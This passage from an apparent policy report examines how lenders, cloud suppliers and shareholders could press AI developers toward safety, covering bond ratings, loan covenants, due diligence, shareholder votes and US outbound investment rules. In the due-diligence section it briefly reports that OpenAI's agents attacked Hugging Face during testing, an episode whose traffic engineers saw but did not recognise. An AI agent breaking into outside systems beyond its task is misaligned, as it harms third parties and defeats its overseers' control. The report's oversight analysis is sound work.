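The Hyperion bonds were open only to large institutions under the SEC's Rule 144A, which lets a borrower sell bonds without filing a public prospectus. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that other data centre developers, such as TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, raised billions of dollars the same way after Hyperion. Most such offerings get at least one rating from Moody's, S&P or Fitch, according to Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds*, so the rating is often the best public evidence about the debt. S&P rated Hyperion's bonds A+ and explained why in a webinar, *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data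 Center Megaproject*.

Determined outsiders have pieced together a lot about the financing. Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs* reports that Meta's annual report put its largest possible loss on the venture at $45.95 billion. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) describes how Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but flagged the decision to leave the debt off the balance sheet as a critical audit matter, a matter requiring especially difficult judgement. *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026) charts the vehicle's structure and main bondholders.

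Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, addressed to the Louisiana regulator, explains what would happen if Meta left. Its explanation repeats The Wall Street Journal's almost word for word, so the two are not independent sources on this point.

An outsider can therefore learn from these documents who owns Hyperion, who lent to it and who bears the loss if Meta leaves, but little about which models Meta trains there or what safeguards it applies.

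### What a credit rating measures

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. Some agencies also consider how much lenders would recover after a default. Harm to people other than the lenders affects the rating only if it makes the borrower less likely to pay.

When a credit rating agency assesses a data centre, it looks mainly at the tenant, because the rent pays the debt. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a law firm's guide to these financings, explains that the tenant's credit and any guarantee of the rent set the highest rating the bonds can get. A well-drafted lease can help the rating within that limit. The guide says a lease that the tenant can end at any time is a "non-starter". It recommends terms on matters such as rent, repairs and power cuts, but none on what the tenant does with the computers.

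The rating agency KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating, in the lowest investment-grade category, to $14 billion of notes for a data centre campus in Washtenaw County, Michigan. Oracle rents the whole campus. KBRA expects the project to have on average 1.14 times the cash it needs for its debt payments, so its cash could fall by about 12% before it ran short. The agency might lower the rating if construction fell behind, a weaker builder took over, the collateral changed or Oracle's own credit got worse.

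KBRA's announcement names Oracle but no company that would use the campus through Oracle. Oracle may sublet the campus, and needs the landlord's consent only if the new occupant is connected to the landlord. In October 2025 OpenAI had announced that it would use a campus that Related Digital, one of the two sponsors of the notes, was developing in that county. As long as Oracle keeps paying, OpenAI's conduct can change a great deal without affecting the rating.

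Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs strangers $50 billion, and would stop paying rent after a quarter of such disasters. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a missed rent payment. If a strong guarantor would fail to cover the rent in only one of every 50 of those defaults, lenders face an extra risk of 0.01 percentage points a year, while strangers still face an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A reckless developer might look more creditworthy than a careful one for a while, because it would release products and earn revenue sooner.

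The tenant's credit affects what a project pays to borrow. Clifford Chance compares two similar projects that sold bonds about six weeks apart. The project leased directly to a highly rated technology company borrowed at a rate about 0.2 percentage points lower than the one where such a company only guaranteed a weaker tenant. The firm does not treat this as proof, since timing and construction terms also differed. If courts or regulators made AI incidents expensive for tenants, the same link would raise borrowing costs for a dangerous developer's landlord.

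### Conditions that investors could ask suppliers to accept

Ratings leave out these dangers, so an investor who cares about them has to ask for separate terms. Several terms that investors could ask for already exist in a limited form.

| Condition | Already in use | Proposed or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on customers | Checks under sanctions and export rules | Identity checks on all foreign cloud customers; checks on anyone training a very large model |
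| Reports of very large training runs | Developers' own reports under California and EU law | Reports by cloud companies |
| Limits on service | Terms of use that allow a cloud company to suspend a customer | Suspension of a developer that fails an agreed safety standard |
| Covenants | Promises to pay, insure the site and obey the law; environmental and social terms in some loans | AI safety terms |

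American cloud companies may not serve people on US sanctions lists. The Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that they may need a licence to serve a customer linked to China if they know the customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2024 the department had proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those that trained powerful models, but it had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025. The rule would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic, because it was limited to foreign customers.

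A California bill, SB 1047, would have applied to domestic customers too. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify anyone buying enough capacity to train a very large model, ask whether they intended to do so, and be able to shut the work down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Even without a statute, a bank could write similar duties into a loan to a cloud company.

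Cloud companies could detect large training runs without reading a customer's data. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that billing records and technical data, such as the number of chips and the hours of use, often give enough information. With 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in

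10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. A supplier would notice a customer using that many chips for a month. It would find it harder to tell whether the customer was training one model, training several or answering users' questions.

Microsoft has shown that a cloud company can limit service to a powerful customer. In September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. But it acted only after journalists told it what to look for.

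Project finance loans can include covenants about harm to other people. Under the Equator Principles, a voluntary code, banks require borrowers on large projects to assess environmental and social damage and promise in the loan contract to manage it. These terms could cover a data centre's water use or gas turbines, but they do not address the AI models it runs. Bank of America and Citi, which are arranging part of the $63 billion Broadcom deal, left the list of signatories in 2024.

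An AI safety covenant would need a remedy that lenders were willing to use. Lenders that declared a default and seized the chips would have to find another user for them. Andrew Giudici of KBRA told Fortune, according to UA.News, that TPUs are riskier in this respect than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them. A higher interest rate would be a more credible remedy, since the data centre could keep running. A penalty of 0.25 percentage points on $43.5 billion would cost the borrower about $109 million a year.

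Lenders could also make each release of money depend on a safety report. This would suit loans drawn in stages, as in Apollo's deal with Broadcom. But Apollo presents that deal as "committed, certain capital", and the borrower was paying for that certainty. Lenders who wanted the right to hold money back would probably have to offer a lower interest rate or lose the business to other lenders.

### Would the conditions work?

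Anthropic runs its computing capacity as one pool and does not disclose how it divides it among training, research and customers. Its own software spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. If Microsoft agreed to host Anthropic's customer workloads but no training, Anthropic could move those workloads to Microsoft and train on the capacity this freed at Google. A condition on one supplier, or on the chips in one special-purpose vehicle, would change where Anthropic trained its models but not necessarily how much training it did.

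Reporting has the same gap. A developer could do 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations of training with one supplier and 0.4 × 10²⁶ with another, and the total would pass the threshold even though neither supplier's share did. Splitting a single stage of training between distant sites is difficult, but a developer can do the first stage in one place and later stages in another. To close the gap, suppliers would have to report smaller amounts to an office that could add them up, or investors would have to get the total from the developer.

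Anthropic is also reducing the role of cloud companies. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the land, power and daily operation of a data centre while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Cloud companies' customer checks would then cover less of Anthropic's work. The landlord and the lender would still be involved, but neither normally monitors what runs on the chips.

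Confidential contracts make it hard for shareholders to know whether a supplier keeps its promises. Cloud companies already pay independent accountants to test their security controls, and share the reports with customers in confidence. An auditor could similarly give shareholders some assurance by inspecting a supplier's contracts and billing records, without publishing them, and reporting how many large customers the supplier had checked, refused or suspended. The auditor would still need a definition of an unacceptable customer.

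Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are suppliers that also develop AI models competing with Anthropic's. If any of them could decide alone that Anthropic was unsafe, it might use that power to hurt a rival, or ignore the same faults in its own models. A lender should therefore ask for a standard that an outside body applies to every developer, including the supplier itself.

Customers can sometimes switch suppliers. After Microsoft limited its service to the Israeli unit, The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon. A large AI developer would find this much harder, because it needs far more capacity and suppliers have little to spare. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. That is more than a third of the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic's five largest deals with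 stated amounts.

In 2027, SpaceX will be able to leave its contract with 90 days' notice, so it could threaten to do so unless it gets new safety terms. Suppliers with firmer contracts are less able to do this. If Amazon withheld capacity over a condition not in its contract, it could commit a breach that would free Anthropic from its $110 billion commitment. Investors who want such conditions should ask for them before suppliers sign new contracts or borrow for new sites. The TPU capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031 may offer one opportunity, because payments for it already depend on conditions for deploying the chips.

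## Due diligence, investor interviews and shareholder votes

Investors who want a developer to accept safety conditions need to learn how it decides to train and release its models, so they know which conditions would matter. They usually do this through due diligence before investing. Afterwards, they can talk to the company, vote their shares or sell them.

### From first screening to monitoring

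In 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published general guidance on due diligence, recommending that companies identify harm connected with their business, prevent or reduce it, track and report the results, and help repair any damage. The OECD had already applied the same approach to institutional investors, including those with small shareholdings, in a 2017 paper.

Newer guides cover AI, but they focus mostly on companies that use it. Abrams, who leads human rights work at PRI, a UN-supported investor network, suggests that investors first ask which AI systems a company uses, who on its board is responsible, and how it identifies and escalates risks. Investors need to ask more detailed questions of a company that builds advanced models, so the table adapts the guides to such a developer.

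| Step | Evidence to request | Reason to stop or dig deeper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | Current and past safety frameworks, model reports, outside ratings, known incidents | No framework, or a weakened promise that the company cannot explain |
| 2. Documents | Full results of tests for dangerous capabilities, a log of incidents and near misses, computing power spent on safety, contracts with outside testers | Summaries only, or testers who may not publish |
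| 3. Interviews | Separate talks with the chief executive, the head of safety, a director and an engineer who runs tests | Different answers about who can stop a release |
| 4. Outside checks | An independent audit, or talks with testers whom the company did not suggest | Refusal to give an auditor access |
| 5. Decision | A memo that records the main dangers, the evidence for each safeguard and the conditions of investing | Nobody can name a finding that would have led to a refusal |
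| 6. Monitoring | The same safety figures every quarter, changes to the framework, prompt notice of serious incidents | Late notices, or figures whose definition keeps changing |

Before screening companies, an investor has to decide which harms count. The *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026), from SHARE, a Canadian organisation that works for institutional investors, distinguishes between risks to a single company, risks that spread across sectors or countries, and an investment's effects on society and the environment. A fund concerned only with risks to the company may need little more than ordinary financial due diligence.

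A large fund also has to decide which companies to spend its time on. *Achieving effective AI governance*, from Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, offers investors a way to do this. Railpen looks at a company's role in the AI value chain, how far its operations depend on AI, and its sector, according to an interview published by Diligent, which sells software to company boards. Developers would presumably rank near the top. Svystunova, who heads social research at the asset manager Amundi, puts more emphasis on companies that deploy AI, because they account for much of the social risk in a typical portfolio. That makes sense for discrimination or badly designed workplaces, but less so for loss of control, which can happen before any customer is involved, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

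For the document review, Moreira Tomei and colleagues list seven subjects on which companies could standardise their disclosures: data and privacy, energy, the allocation of computing power, intended model behaviour, interpretability (how well people can explain what happens inside a model), open-source practices, and adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave). An investor worried about catastrophe should start with adversarial testing, intended behaviour and computing power. Energy data is more useful for judging a developer's climate impact than for judging whether anyone can control its models.

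Some due diligence material is free. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses voluntary reports by 20 organisations on topics such as risk management, governance and safety research. The organisations wrote these reports themselves, so the reports are most useful as claims that investors can check against internal documents.

The wording of a request can determine what an investor learns. If an investor had asked OpenAI in June 2026 whether its agents had broken into another company, the honest answer would have been no. A request for every unexplained network connection might have revealed the traffic that engineers had seen in May, but the investor would still have needed someone able to recognise the traffic's importance.

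Few investors have someone who can assess a developer's safety and security claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a system of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, who would check these claims using deep access to non-public information. Many investors could then rely on one audit, which would be much cheaper than each commissioning its own. If a thorough review cost $500,000, that would be 0.25% of a $200 million stake, but 25% of the $2 million that a pension fund might have in the same developer through a venture fund.

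The pension fund in that example should question its general partner instead. It could ask what the general partner requested from the developer, what the developer refused to provide, and whether anyone outside the deal team read the answers. One respondent to the survey in Glass Lewis' *The Current Strategic Landscape for Investment Stewardship* already deals almost entirely with asset managers in private markets.

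Private developers can answer investors' questions in confidence more freely than listed ones can. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a US-listed company that gives selected investors material information must also make it public, unless those investors agree to keep it secret. Investors who agree generally cannot trade until the information becomes public or stops being material. Investors should therefore mostly ask Anthropic for better public reporting, but a large investor can still ask OpenAI for internal test results before joining a funding round.

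### Who can stop a system?

Documents describe a company's procedures, but they may not reveal whether anyone would use them when a delay was expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three questions that AI companies and their funders should answer in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for the decision to go ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
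3. What will happen once AI systems develop new ones too quickly for people to test?

A proper answer must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that the company has used or tested under independent observation. If the company has never used or tested one, it should say so rather than describe a process.

The most informative number is probably how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. For example, a developer might report that staff challenged 12 of its 40 major decisions in a year, and that five of those 12 were changed and none were stopped. The five changes are evidence that objections have an effect, but the absence of stops could mean either that nothing dangerous came up or that nobody dared to object when it did. Companies could inflate the number by staging objections to trivial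 decisions, so an investor should ask an auditor to read a sample of the records.

The proposal also requires the challenge to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. That independence is hard to achieve at a company that pays its staff partly in shares. The public would see who made the decision but not who objected, so that junior employees could object safely. Investors who want to interview the objectors should respect that protection.

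Anthropic's safety framework shows how a developer could answer the three questions. In a version quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy a model. Before proceeding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic scored 75% in the rating for having oversight bodies besides its board. An investor using the three questions would be stricter, because the quoted passages let the trust hear about a deployment and comment on policy but give it no power to block a release. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so a new investor should ask the questions again.

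When Anthropic set up the trust, it also gave it the right to choose some directors, and eventually a majority. Replacing directors would probably take too long to stop a model due out next week, but directors chosen by the trust may be more willing to object. An investor could ask the company for an example of a decision that changed because the board or the trust disagreed.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators permanent access comparable to an employee's. That access should let evaluators learn far more than any shareholder can. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. Investors should find out what happens if an evaluator objects the day before a release, and whether the company can end the arrangement afterwards.

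For the third question, the paper proposes that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Suppose a developer needs 90 days to build a model and 60 days to test it. If AI then cuts the building time to 45 days while testing still takes 60, the next model is ready before the tests on the last one finish. A fund could request a meeting whenever the ratio of testing time to building time exceeds 1. A developer could lower the ratio by testing less, so the figures mean little unless the list of tests stays the same or grows.

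These questions concern people and institutions, but the paper acknowledges that even a well-run company may have a system it cannot technically stop. The paper's evidence is also indirect. It comes from fifty older mechanisms, including referees and trading halts on stock exchanges, almost all of which began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. The list includes only mechanisms that succeeded, so it cannot show how many similar first steps failed.

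Investors can ask themselves the same questions. For a pension fund, the first question becomes who can refuse a popular AI investment and whether that person has ever done so.

### What investors say they want

*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is one of the larger studies of investors' views on these topics. The initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and carried out 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia.

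The roundtables covered what investors could aim for and do in practice, and what support they would need. The study comes from a research strand on AI and finance led by Andrew Sutton, a former banker, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). Its premise is that people who work on AI governance pay little attention to investors, who could do more than they do now. The researchers present the report as a way to start a debate and identify new initiatives. That aim suits a roundtable of about ten people, which can collect ideas but cannot show how common a view is among investors.

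Most people in the sample came from stewardship teams, the staff who talk to companies and vote at shareholder meetings, and they worked mainly on listed companies. Some fund managers took part, and the asset owners could speak about all kinds of investment. The initiative considers its conclusions relevant beyond listed shares. That is doubtful for private developers, because venture capital firms and cloud companies decide who funds them, and a stewardship specialist at an index manager may never see the funding negotiations. People who accept an invitation to discuss AI governance are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues who choose the investments.

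In other interviews and surveys, investors mostly ask for clearer oversight. Between October and December 2025, the accounting firm EY spoke to stewardship leaders at institutions with $55 trillion in assets for *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*. They wanted boards to explain who oversees AI, how directors learn about it, and who is accountable. ISS-Corporate reports a survey in which 58% of investors thought companies that make significant use of AI should now apply a global framework to evaluate its risks. Both firms sell services to companies, so they have a commercial interest in finding that investors expect more of boards.

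A data project by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO advises investors to focus on useful disclosure, directors' expertise, independent assurance and concrete action instead of broad commitments, according to Altiorem's summary in *Responsible AI in practice*. Svystunova finds a similar gap between companies' principles and what they disclose about practical controls.

None of these requests is specific to catastrophic risk. A company could satisfy most of them by appointing a board committee, training its directors and publishing a policy, without letting outsiders examine its most dangerous tests.

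Stewardship teams also have many other things to do. In the Glass Lewis survey, climate change was the most common subject of their talks with companies (71%), followed by board effectiveness (50%). Most respondents owned hundreds or thousands of assets, so even a team that took AI risk seriously might have only a few hours a year for each developer.

### How investors vote

Shareholder proposals are a more concrete test because each investor has to support or oppose a particular request. Most proposals at US companies are advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority vote, though few boards like to.

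*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, covers Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time in 2026. Average support fell to 7.6%, from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024.

New and less popular proposals probably account for much of the latest fall in average support, so the fall need not mean that investors care less. Support for resubmitted proposals barely changed. Support for a report on the data used to train AI went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. At Amazon, support for a request about data centres and climate targets fell from 20.1% to 18.4%.

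One of the least popular shareholder proposals was at Alphabet, where SHARE filed it for the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reproduces the text, a request that Alphabet make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, including risks to human rights. The supporting statement included the complaint that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the written duties of its board committees.

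*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's SEC filings, reports the board's reply that it already had technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The analysis credits the proposal with prompting Alphabet to create the committee, which cannot be right because the proposal's text refers to the October changes. Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee earlier in 2025, to settle a shareholder lawsuit about its conduct under competition law.

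The proposal received 461 million votes, or 3.7%. Most of the opposition came from Alphabet's insiders, who hold Class B shares with ten votes each. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, but outsiders' support can be estimated as

Outside support = F / (T − B)

where F is the number of votes for the proposal, T is the number of votes for, against and abstaining, and B is the number of Class B votes. In millions, this gives 461 / (12,370 − 8,358), or 11.5%.

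The calculation assumes that every Class B share voted against the proposal. The analysis calls this assumption conservative, but it produces the highest possible figure for support among the other shareholders, because it removes as many opposing votes as it can. Alphabet's directors and executives own about 92% of the Class B shares. Removing only their votes lowers the figure to about 10%.

The table shows both versions for other Alphabet proposals. The Meta calculation is based on the assumption that the founder cast all of his 60.8% of the voting power against the proposal. The result is a minimum because some other shareholders will not have voted.

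| Company and request | Support in the official count | Estimated support among outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7% | 10–11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 25–29% |
| Alphabet: report on data used to train AI | 12.2% | 32–38% |
| Alphabet: report on climate goals and data centres | 7.3% | 19–23% |
| Meta: report on data used to train AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
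| Meta: report on data centres and emissions | 6.9% | At least 18% |
| Amazon: report on data centres and emissions | 18.4% | Similar, as each share has one vote |

In the official counts, support for the climate proposals was more than twice as high at Amazon as at Alphabet or Meta. Among outside shareholders, support was probably around a fifth at all three companies, so most of the difference comes from founders' votes.

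A proposal on training data by the same sponsor, the conservative National Legal and Policy Center, won about 36% of the vote in December 2024 at Microsoft, where no shareholder has extra votes. That is within the range for Alphabet's outside shareholders.

Other counts look higher because they cover different companies or use a different measure. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) counts 18 AI proposals in 2025, of which eight won more than 20% of independent votes and five more than 30%. Altiorem reports average support of about 30% for the 2024 and 2025 seasons. For the 18 proposals to average 30% in 2025, the top five would have needed to average at least 50%, even if the other 13 had scored as high as Majority Action's count allows. Higher support in 2024 therefore probably raised Altiorem's average considerably.

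### Why words and votes differ

In the ISS survey, 58% of investors wanted a framework for AI risk, yet at most 11.5% of Alphabet's outside votes went to a proposal for clearer oversight of AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from a survey and the other from a vote on a single company's proposal. Some investors may also find it easier to express concern than to oppose a board, but there are other plausible explanations.

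Shareholder votes are counted by share, while a survey usually counts each respondent once. OECD's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* describes how voting rights have become concentrated in a few large institutions as money has moved into index funds. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside shareholder in Alphabet, had 2.5% of the votes, or about 355 million, which is more than three-quarters of the total that the audit committee proposal received. A few large managers can therefore decide whether support looks negligible or respectable, regardless of what hundreds of smaller investors think.

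Savers can check how their funds voted. US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds list their votes for the year to June on Form N-PX, which they file with the SEC by the end of August. A saver could compare a manager's published views on AI with its votes on related shareholder proposals.

Investors can also agree with a proposal's aim but dislike its solution. Glass Lewis thinks shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless the sponsor identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that some may worry about overloading audit committees. The results fit this explanation, since Alphabet's outside shareholders gave about three times as much support to a report on training data as to a new duty for the audit committee. At Amazon, Glass Lewis reports 0.001% support for an AI advisory council focused on workers, which is so low that it may be an error.

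The votes are little guide to investors' views on loss of control or severe misuse, because none of the proposals in the table includes a request for the results of dangerous-capability tests or the name of the person who can stop a model. A proposal modelled on the three questions would be a better test. Shareholders could use it to ask a company to publish who has the authority to halt training, when that person last used or tested that authority, and how long safety checks take compared with development. Investors who dislike prescriptive proposals might find this easier to support than one that redesigns board committees.

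Some proposals never reach a vote. Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot, and in 2025 the staff agreed with Amazon on five of its 12 requests. Sponsors withdrew three of the other proposals, and the remaining four went to a vote. For the 2026 season, the SEC stopped reviewing most of these requests. Amazon told the SEC that it intended to exclude seven proposals, none of which went to a vote. Alphabet sought to exclude one and Meta none, so Amazon was not typical of the three, but its case shows that a company can limit what its shareholders vote on even when all its shares have equal votes.

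### How extra votes protect founders

Companies can give founders control by issuing a class of shares with several votes each. If founders' shares have k votes and everyone else's have one, the founders have a majority once they own more than

1 / (k + 1)

of the shares. With ten votes per share, that is about 9.1%. Shares without any votes lower the requirement further. At Alphabet, Class B makes up only 6.9% of all shares but has 58.9% of the votes, partly because the Class C shares, 45% of the total, have none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7%.

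Outside shareholders at Alphabet cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. Even if every Class A share had supported the audit committee proposal, it would have received 5.8 billion votes, fewer than the almost 8.4 billion that Class B shares carry. A fund that owns Alphabet only through Class C shares cannot vote, so an investor who plans to vote should check which class it holds.

Outside shareholders have backed equal voting rights. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% of the vote in 2026, which implies support from between 82% and 96% of outside votes. A similar proposal at Meta won 26.5%, which implies support from at least two-thirds of outside votes. Both failed because insiders cast their extra votes against them.

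Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, a company may exclude a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject in the past three years and the latest vote fell below a set threshold. The threshold is 5% if they have voted on it once in the past five years and 15% if they have voted twice. The audit committee proposal fell below 5%. The one on training data won about 12% in both 2025 and 2026, so Alphabet could probably exclude it in 2027, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* describes it as eligible to return. If all Class B shares vote against a proposal, it needs about 46% of the other votes to reach 15%.

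Anthropic also has a class of stock with extra votes, the Class F share, and its founders control a majority of the votes. An investor should check the prospectus for how many votes any such share has, whether it loses them when the owner sells or leaves the company, and whether the extra votes expire on a fixed date. They should also check how the founders' votes interact with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose directors. If the founders can change or abolish the trust, its independence depends partly on them.

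People who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 cannot file a proposal to test this before November 2027. Under ownership rules the SEC also adopted in 2020, a shareholder must first have held at least $25,000 of stock for a year, or smaller amounts for longer. These buyers' first proposals would probably reach a vote in 2028.

Founder control can also help safety. Founders who believe a model is dangerous can delay it even if most shareholders want the revenue, and outsiders cannot easily replace them with more compliant managers. If Dario Amodei means to keep his promise to take as long as necessary, Anthropic's share structure makes that easier. But the same structure leaves investors dependent on the founders' judgment even if the founders underestimate the danger.

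### When talks should lead to exclusion

Under the OECD's guidance, an investor can end its involvement after attempts to reduce harm have failed, when it sees no realistic prospect of improvement, or when the harm is very severe. These criteria are hard to apply to an AI developer because the worst harm may never occur or may occur only once. A fund should therefore judge the developer by whether it meets specific requests, without waiting for an accident.

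A fund could ask a developer to name the person who can halt a training run and to test that power within six months with an independent observer present. If the company refuses, the fund could vote against the director responsible for risk, then stop buying the company's new shares and bonds, and finally sell its holdings. At each stage, the fund should state what would make it reverse its decision.

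A large investor has the most influence shortly before a private funding round, a share sale or a bond issue, when the company needs money and wants to avoid public doubts. Alphabet's $85 billion share sale in mid-2026 gave large investors this kind of influence, even though the company's founders could not lose a shareholder vote.

Large US asset managers have a legal reason to be cautious when pressing boards for changes. In February 2025, SEC staff warned investors who own more than 5% of a company that they may have to file a much more detailed ownership report if they make their support for directors conditional on a change they want. A manager can still explain its views on AI oversight and vote accordingly, but it may hesitate to tell a board in advance that it will vote against directors if the board refuses a change. Smaller pension funds with stakes below 5% are freer to make such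 threats, but they have fewer votes to back them.

Investors can gain influence by working together. PRI cites the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition on ethical AI as an example of investors jointly pressing developers. A coalition can share the cost of due diligence and send a company one list of requests instead of several. In the United States, however, investors who act as a group to influence control of a company may have to combine their holdings for the 5% test.

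Votes are most likely to influence companies like Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder can outvote everyone else. A proposal that wins 30% or 40% there can worry directors, because a modest change of opinion would give it a majority. At Alphabet and Meta, the same level of support among outside shareholders amounts to 10% or 15% of the official count, and the board knows the proposal cannot win a majority.

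Votes against directors at founder-controlled companies are also symbolic, though they may embarrass individuals. John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's governance committee, won 85% of the vote in 2026, but only about 54% by the estimate that excludes Class B shares. Opposition seems to depend on how long directors have served, so it is poor evidence of discontent about AI.

Lawsuits can have more effect than shareholder votes at companies whose founders control the votes. The settlement that led to Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee also committed the company to spending $500 million on compliance over ten years, even though its founders controlled the votes. Anthropic's shareholders may have another option because the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Holders of at least $2 million of a listed corporation's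 shares can sue to enforce that duty. But Delaware law gives directors a lot of discretion over the balance, so a suit would probably need evidence that they had ignored a danger or acted in their own interest.

Founder control also weakens the case for keeping shares. The usual objection to selling, made by Broccardo and colleagues, is that the investor gives up a vote, but this matters little when the vote can never win. An investor who sells shares in Alphabet or Meta mainly loses access to management and the right to sue as a shareholder. If a fund has met with such a company several times and still cannot find out who could stop a dangerous system, it gives up very little by selling.

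## Funding restrictions in law, fund policy and contracts

Laws, fund policies and contracts can all restrict funding, but they differ in who decides, what triggers them and how a breach is discovered.

| | Law | Fund policy | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A legislature or ministry | The fund's board, or the government for a state fund | The investor and the fund manager or company, by negotiation |
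| What triggers it | Facts named in the rule, such as country, technology and training compute | The fund's own criteria, such as links to weapons or rights abuses | Whatever the two sides agreed, such as a failed safety test |
| What money it stops | Covered deals by everyone within the law's reach | The fund's own purchases and holdings | The investor's share of a deal, or money it has promised but not yet paid |
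| How a breach comes to light | Official monitoring, tips and subpoenas | Published holdings, auditors and members | Reports, inspection rights and lawsuits |

### The US rule on investment in Chinese technology

The US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program restricts American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. President Biden ordered it in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024), American investors bring, along with money, prestige, management help, contacts and easier access to further funding, which could speed up technology that China uses for military purposes. The rule therefore exempts most passive investment.

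It covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies and funds organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. These investors must also prevent prohibited deals by foreign entities they control. An American executive at a foreign firm may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American investor.

The rule applies when investors buy shares or convertible debt in a covered company, enter a joint venture with one, or set up a business in China that would do covered work. It also applies to loans that come with shareholder-like rights, such as a board seat, but not to ordinary loans or consulting contracts. A company is covered if it works on one of the listed technologies and has close ties to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, such as having its headquarters there or being at least half owned by Chinese investors.

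AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024) reproduces the regulation. For AI it sets these tests:

| What the Chinese company develops | What a US investor must do |
|---|---|
| A system trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | Not invest |
| A system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
| A system intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Not invest |
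| Any other system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing |
| Any other system intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing |
| Most other AI systems | Nothing |

The rule prohibits investment in companies that make the most powerful processors, the software and machines needed to produce them, or quantum computers. Investors in makers of simpler chips only have to notify the Treasury.

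The exceptions are wide. Americans may buy publicly traded securities, and shares in US index funds and mutual funds, as long as they get no more than a normal minority shareholder's rights. A limited partner's stake in a foreign fund is exempt if it is worth $2 million or less, or if the fund promises by contract not to use the investor's money for covered deals. Investors can also ask for a national interest exemption.

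The Treasury doesn't approve deals in advance or publish a list of covered companies. Investors have to find out for themselves whether a company is covered, and the Treasury can treat them as knowing anything that a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed. It considers what they asked, which written guarantees they sought, and whether they ignored warning signs such as evasive answers.

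### A $20 million deal under the rule

Suppose a US venture capital fund wants to buy $20 million of new shares in a private Shanghai company that has trained its own chatbot. The investor is American, the deal is a purchase of shares and the company is Chinese, so the next question is what the company develops.

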